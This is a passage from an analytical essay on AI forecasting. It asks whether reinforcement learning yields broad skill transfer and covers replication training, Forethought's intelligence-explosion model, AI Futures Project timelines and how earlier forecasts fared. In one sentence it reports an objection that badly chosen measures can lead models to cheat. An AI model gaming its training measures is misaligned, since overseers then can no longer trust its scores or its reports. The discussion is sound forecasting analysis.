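if the model attempts each problem as often as R1 did. Barnett and colleagues are unsure about that, and give 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. They compare this to the work that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game *GTA V*. Estimates for such projects normally count working years of about 2,000 hours, though, and 6,000 years of continuous work is about 26,000 working years.

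The calculation shows how much practice material a developer would need in order to spend that much on computing. It doesn't show that this amount would make agents general, and years of practice don't measure how varied the practice is. Barnett and colleagues expect much of the material to come from "replication training", in which a model rebuilds an existing program from a detailed specification and a computer checks that the copy behaves the same way. Thousands of years of this might do little for work unlike programming. Goddard and colleagues' models, when trained on a narrow range of tasks, failed on tasks far outside that range however many they practised within it. Barnett and colleagues also doubt that replication training would fully automate labour, because an excellent programmer isn't necessarily a competent manager. That doubt is hard to reconcile with their prediction of agents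 that adapt to entirely new tasks.

Critics reply that reinforcement learning improves models too slowly for the analogy to hold. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites an estimate that the philosopher Toby Ord pieced together from OpenAI's published charts. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow about a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. Barnett and colleagues had proposed a thousandfold increase. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) likewise observed that companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning that year without a very large jump in ability. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024.

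This reply is weaker than it was in 2025 because the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months. It also concerns how much reinforcement learning is done, while the prediction depends on how varied it is.

### Why companies still train skills one by one

Patel's 2025 essay draws the opposite conclusion from the same environments. It takes up the comparison with expert systems from that year's exchange, then turns to the companies that were paying to teach models how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that if they won't, AI that can do everything a person can is not close.

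Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train for it. Patel thinks this reply misses why people are worth employing. Nobody would profit from building a training system for the way one lab prepares its slides, then another for that lab's next small task.

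The dilemma is less convincing than the example. A company should train a skill directly whenever the skill will earn more than the training costs, which can be true even if each new skill needs less training than the last. Training a model once to use a common tool is also cheaper than having every copy learn it separately for each customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals but replies that most jobs depend heavily on company-specific knowledge, which central training can't easily supply.

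Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, is more pessimistic about transfer. It predicts that reinforcement learning will make language models reliable in some fixed environments, but that they will fail outside those environments. It argues that models can solve only problems whose solutions were in their training data, and problems very similar to those. On this view, models seem to generalize further only because people don't know well what the training data contains.

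This would explain why a model can do one task and fail at another that looks almost the same to a person. The new theorems and GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games seem to count against this explanation, but both may be examples of near transfer. Unless forecasters specify the size of the neighbourhoods in advance, they can count almost any success as inside one. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements has the same weakness.

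### Automation without far transfer

A company might not need far transfer if it could train every valuable skill quickly enough. A reader's reply to Patel's 2025 essay describes how AI agents could run this process themselves. They would identify the skills customers needed, build environments to teach those skills, and use the environments to train the next version of the model. If the agents needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but 10,000 copies gathered it at once, they would learn the job in a tenth of the time a person takes.

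This works only where many copies can practise. The reader gives winning a war as an exception, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Patel's biologist is a more ordinary exception. If one laboratory has a few hundred slides, extra copies of the model can't gather more experience of how that laboratory prepares them. A plateau would therefore delay automation most for work that is rare or specific to one place.

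Forethought suggests automating AI research before other work. It expects this to lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing many more chips. One result would be a way of learning that needs no more data than people do. Collecting data for the rest of the economy would then be fairly quick. If 1,000 people in the same job recorded their work for four months, the records would cover over 300 years of experience. Some companies would refuse to share these records with an AI developer, but the developer could offer each of them a model trained for its use alone. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

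On this account, AI would eventually need few examples to learn a new job, as escape velocity predicts. The cause would be a better learning algorithm rather than broader training, so today's methods could plateau, perhaps only temporarily.

Forethought expects shortages of data to slow the explosion in two main ways. Models learned today's techniques from millions of articles and programs written by people, and no such collection will exist for techniques that AI invents. Training data will also be harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can produce. Forethought argues that each obstacle lengthens every step of progress by about the same proportion, so the steps still get shorter. If the first step takes time $t$, each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time before it, and the obstacles multiply every step by $s$, the total is

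$$T = s\,(t + rt + r^2t + \dots) = \frac{s\,t}{1 - r}$$

With a first step of 12 months and $r = 0.5$, the whole process takes 24 months without obstacles. If obstacles make every step take 50% longer, the process takes 36 months, but each step is still half as long as the last. This argument depends on $s$ staying constant. If the obstacles doubled at every step, every step would take as long as the first. Forethought gives reasons to expect $s$ to stay constant, but nobody has observed an AI system teach itself a succession of techniques that it invented.

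Forethought also concedes that generalization from reinforcement learning "still seems to be fairly limited". If this continues, developers may have to create data for most parts of AI research before AI can take it over. They might record researchers' screens or build environments for one research task after another. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay the start of the explosion. A plateau would then matter most at the beginning, before AI had invented the better learning algorithm that would make the plateau irrelevant. AI companies have an advantage here because they can watch their own researchers at work and see exactly where the models fail.

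### Patel's change of mind

In 2025 Patel called this route "super implausible". He doubted that an AI system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects this to happen and to produce superintelligence (AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field) by 2030.

Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, although there was little evidence that it could ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this problem-solving ability is even more useful in AI research, because an AI company is satisfied with a training method that works, while mathematicians mostly want to understand why something is true. Testing huge numbers of ideas and combining techniques from neighbouring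 fields could therefore achieve a lot.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says today's models are still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, for example, but can't do the work of his video editor. He does not conclude that these models transfer their skills widely. Instead, he expects narrow progress in AI research to produce better learning algorithms, which would then improve AI in general.

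Cindy Wu objects that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because a badly chosen measure can lead models to cheat. Patel answers that AI research already has good general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These would help with well-defined problems. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at deciding what would count as evidence and when to abandon an idea, and an agent doesn't learn to make those decisions from a good measure of the final result. Stronger models may do better.

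### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a similar argument with dates and probabilities in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They call AI this capable a superhuman AI researcher, and all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

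Their main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (This is close to $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74.) They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

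| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
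| A simple model of an intelligence explosion by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| The group's own model, limited to cases that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

These methods estimate how soon AI will be able to take over AI research. They don't measure how much training an agent needs for an unfamiliar kind of work. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that people who expect slower progress usually dispute the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an expert in every field, because they think collecting data outside AI research will delay it. METR's assessment provides no evidence about whether collecting this data will cause a delay.

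Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the update, expects current models' need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI has automated AI research (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode of Patel's podcast, 2026). The forecast for 2027 therefore depends on transfer mainly within AI research, where models still have to get from writing code to judging which experiments are worth running. The forecast for all expert work also requires either far transfer or discovering a learning method that makes far transfer unnecessary.

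Tadepalli also doubts that AI is speeding up research as much as Lifland and colleagues think. Some of Anthropic's acceleration could come from giving researchers more computing power for experiments. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies people work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is higher, but not by much. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic researchers had reported working up to 12 times as fast.

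Other forecasters also expect rapid progress, but think it will lead to less or take longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research within a few years. This would make experiments much easier but would not dramatically change the nature of the models.

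Ege Erdil, one of the three who predicted the GPT-3 moment, now works at Google DeepMind and argued against Kokotajlo in the debate. He gives a 10–20% chance that AI research will speed itself up dramatically within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. That date is compatible with his prediction of a GPT-3 moment, because agents could learn new tasks from a few examples while companies still took many years to automate work that involves machines, buildings or other people.

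### Forecasts that can be checked

In *The Problem with Reasoners* (2024), the AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin doubted that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 would improve much outside fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The strong claim that training in such fields doesn't help elsewhere is wrong. When Huan and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, it also improved at other kinds of reasoning. The weaker claim that models would improve less in other fields has held up better, since they still do worse on METR's judgement tasks than on tasks with checkable answers. Frontier models have improved in many other fields since 2024, but this doesn't refute McLaughlin, because companies may have trained them in those fields directly.

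*A Bear Case* made more specific predictions. One was that reports of AI producing innovations on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked, which the mathematics results of 2026 have shown to be wrong. It also predicted that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to AI solving mathematics, and warned that its other predictions might fail if they did. AI has not solved mathematics, but it has come much further than the essay predicted. The essay's central prediction, that current methods won't produce broadly capable agents by the 2030s, can't be scored yet.

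Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. In March 2025, Todd expected the main drivers of progress, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, to keep working through 2028. So far they have, but he underestimated what models would be able to do by the end of 2026.

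The AI Futures Project's forecasts were also too slow. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates its own development. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update, in August, changed little. Even the group's most aggressive forecast at that time gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November.

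Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt thought there were reasonable arguments that METR's time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it did not.

None of these forecasts directly tests transfer, though Erdil's predictions for 2027 come somewhat closer. He expects robots that can fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any game on Steam, an online shop with a huge range of video games. A developer is unlikely to train an agent on every game in the shop, so success on all of them would require at least near transfer. The agent would provide better evidence of far transfer if it also quickly learned games unlike any it had practised.

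### Why fast progress is weak evidence

The forecasters who expected faster progress have been right more often, but this does little to support escape velocity. The number of new skills that companies can teach their models in a year is roughly

$$\text{new skills} = \frac{\text{spending}}{\text{training needed per skill} \times \text{price of training}}$$

Suppose transfer has reached a plateau, so the training needed per skill no longer falls. If companies triple their spending and AI halves the price of training by writing the environments, they can teach six times as many skills as the year before. The same would be true if spending and prices stayed the same and better transfer cut the training needed per skill to a sixth. The two cases look alike to outsiders, because companies publish their models' scores but not what they spent on each skill.

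How much a forecaster should learn from fast progress depends on how surprising it would have been under each hypothesis. Suppose someone thought the two equally likely, and expected fast progress with a probability of 90% under escape velocity and 75% under a plateau. After seeing fast progress, they should put the probability of escape velocity at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.90}{0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.75} \approx 0.55$$

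or 55%, up from 50%. Someone who thinks a plateau would have made fast progress very unlikely should change their mind much more. But a plateau limits transfer, and companies have also had more computing, more environments and help from AI itself.

Models have advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, where companies can cheaply score millions of attempts, but Patel still can't use one as his video editor. This unevenness is slight evidence for a plateau, which would explain it more directly than escape velocity would, although a single weak skill, such as inaccurate clicking, could also explain the failure at video editing.
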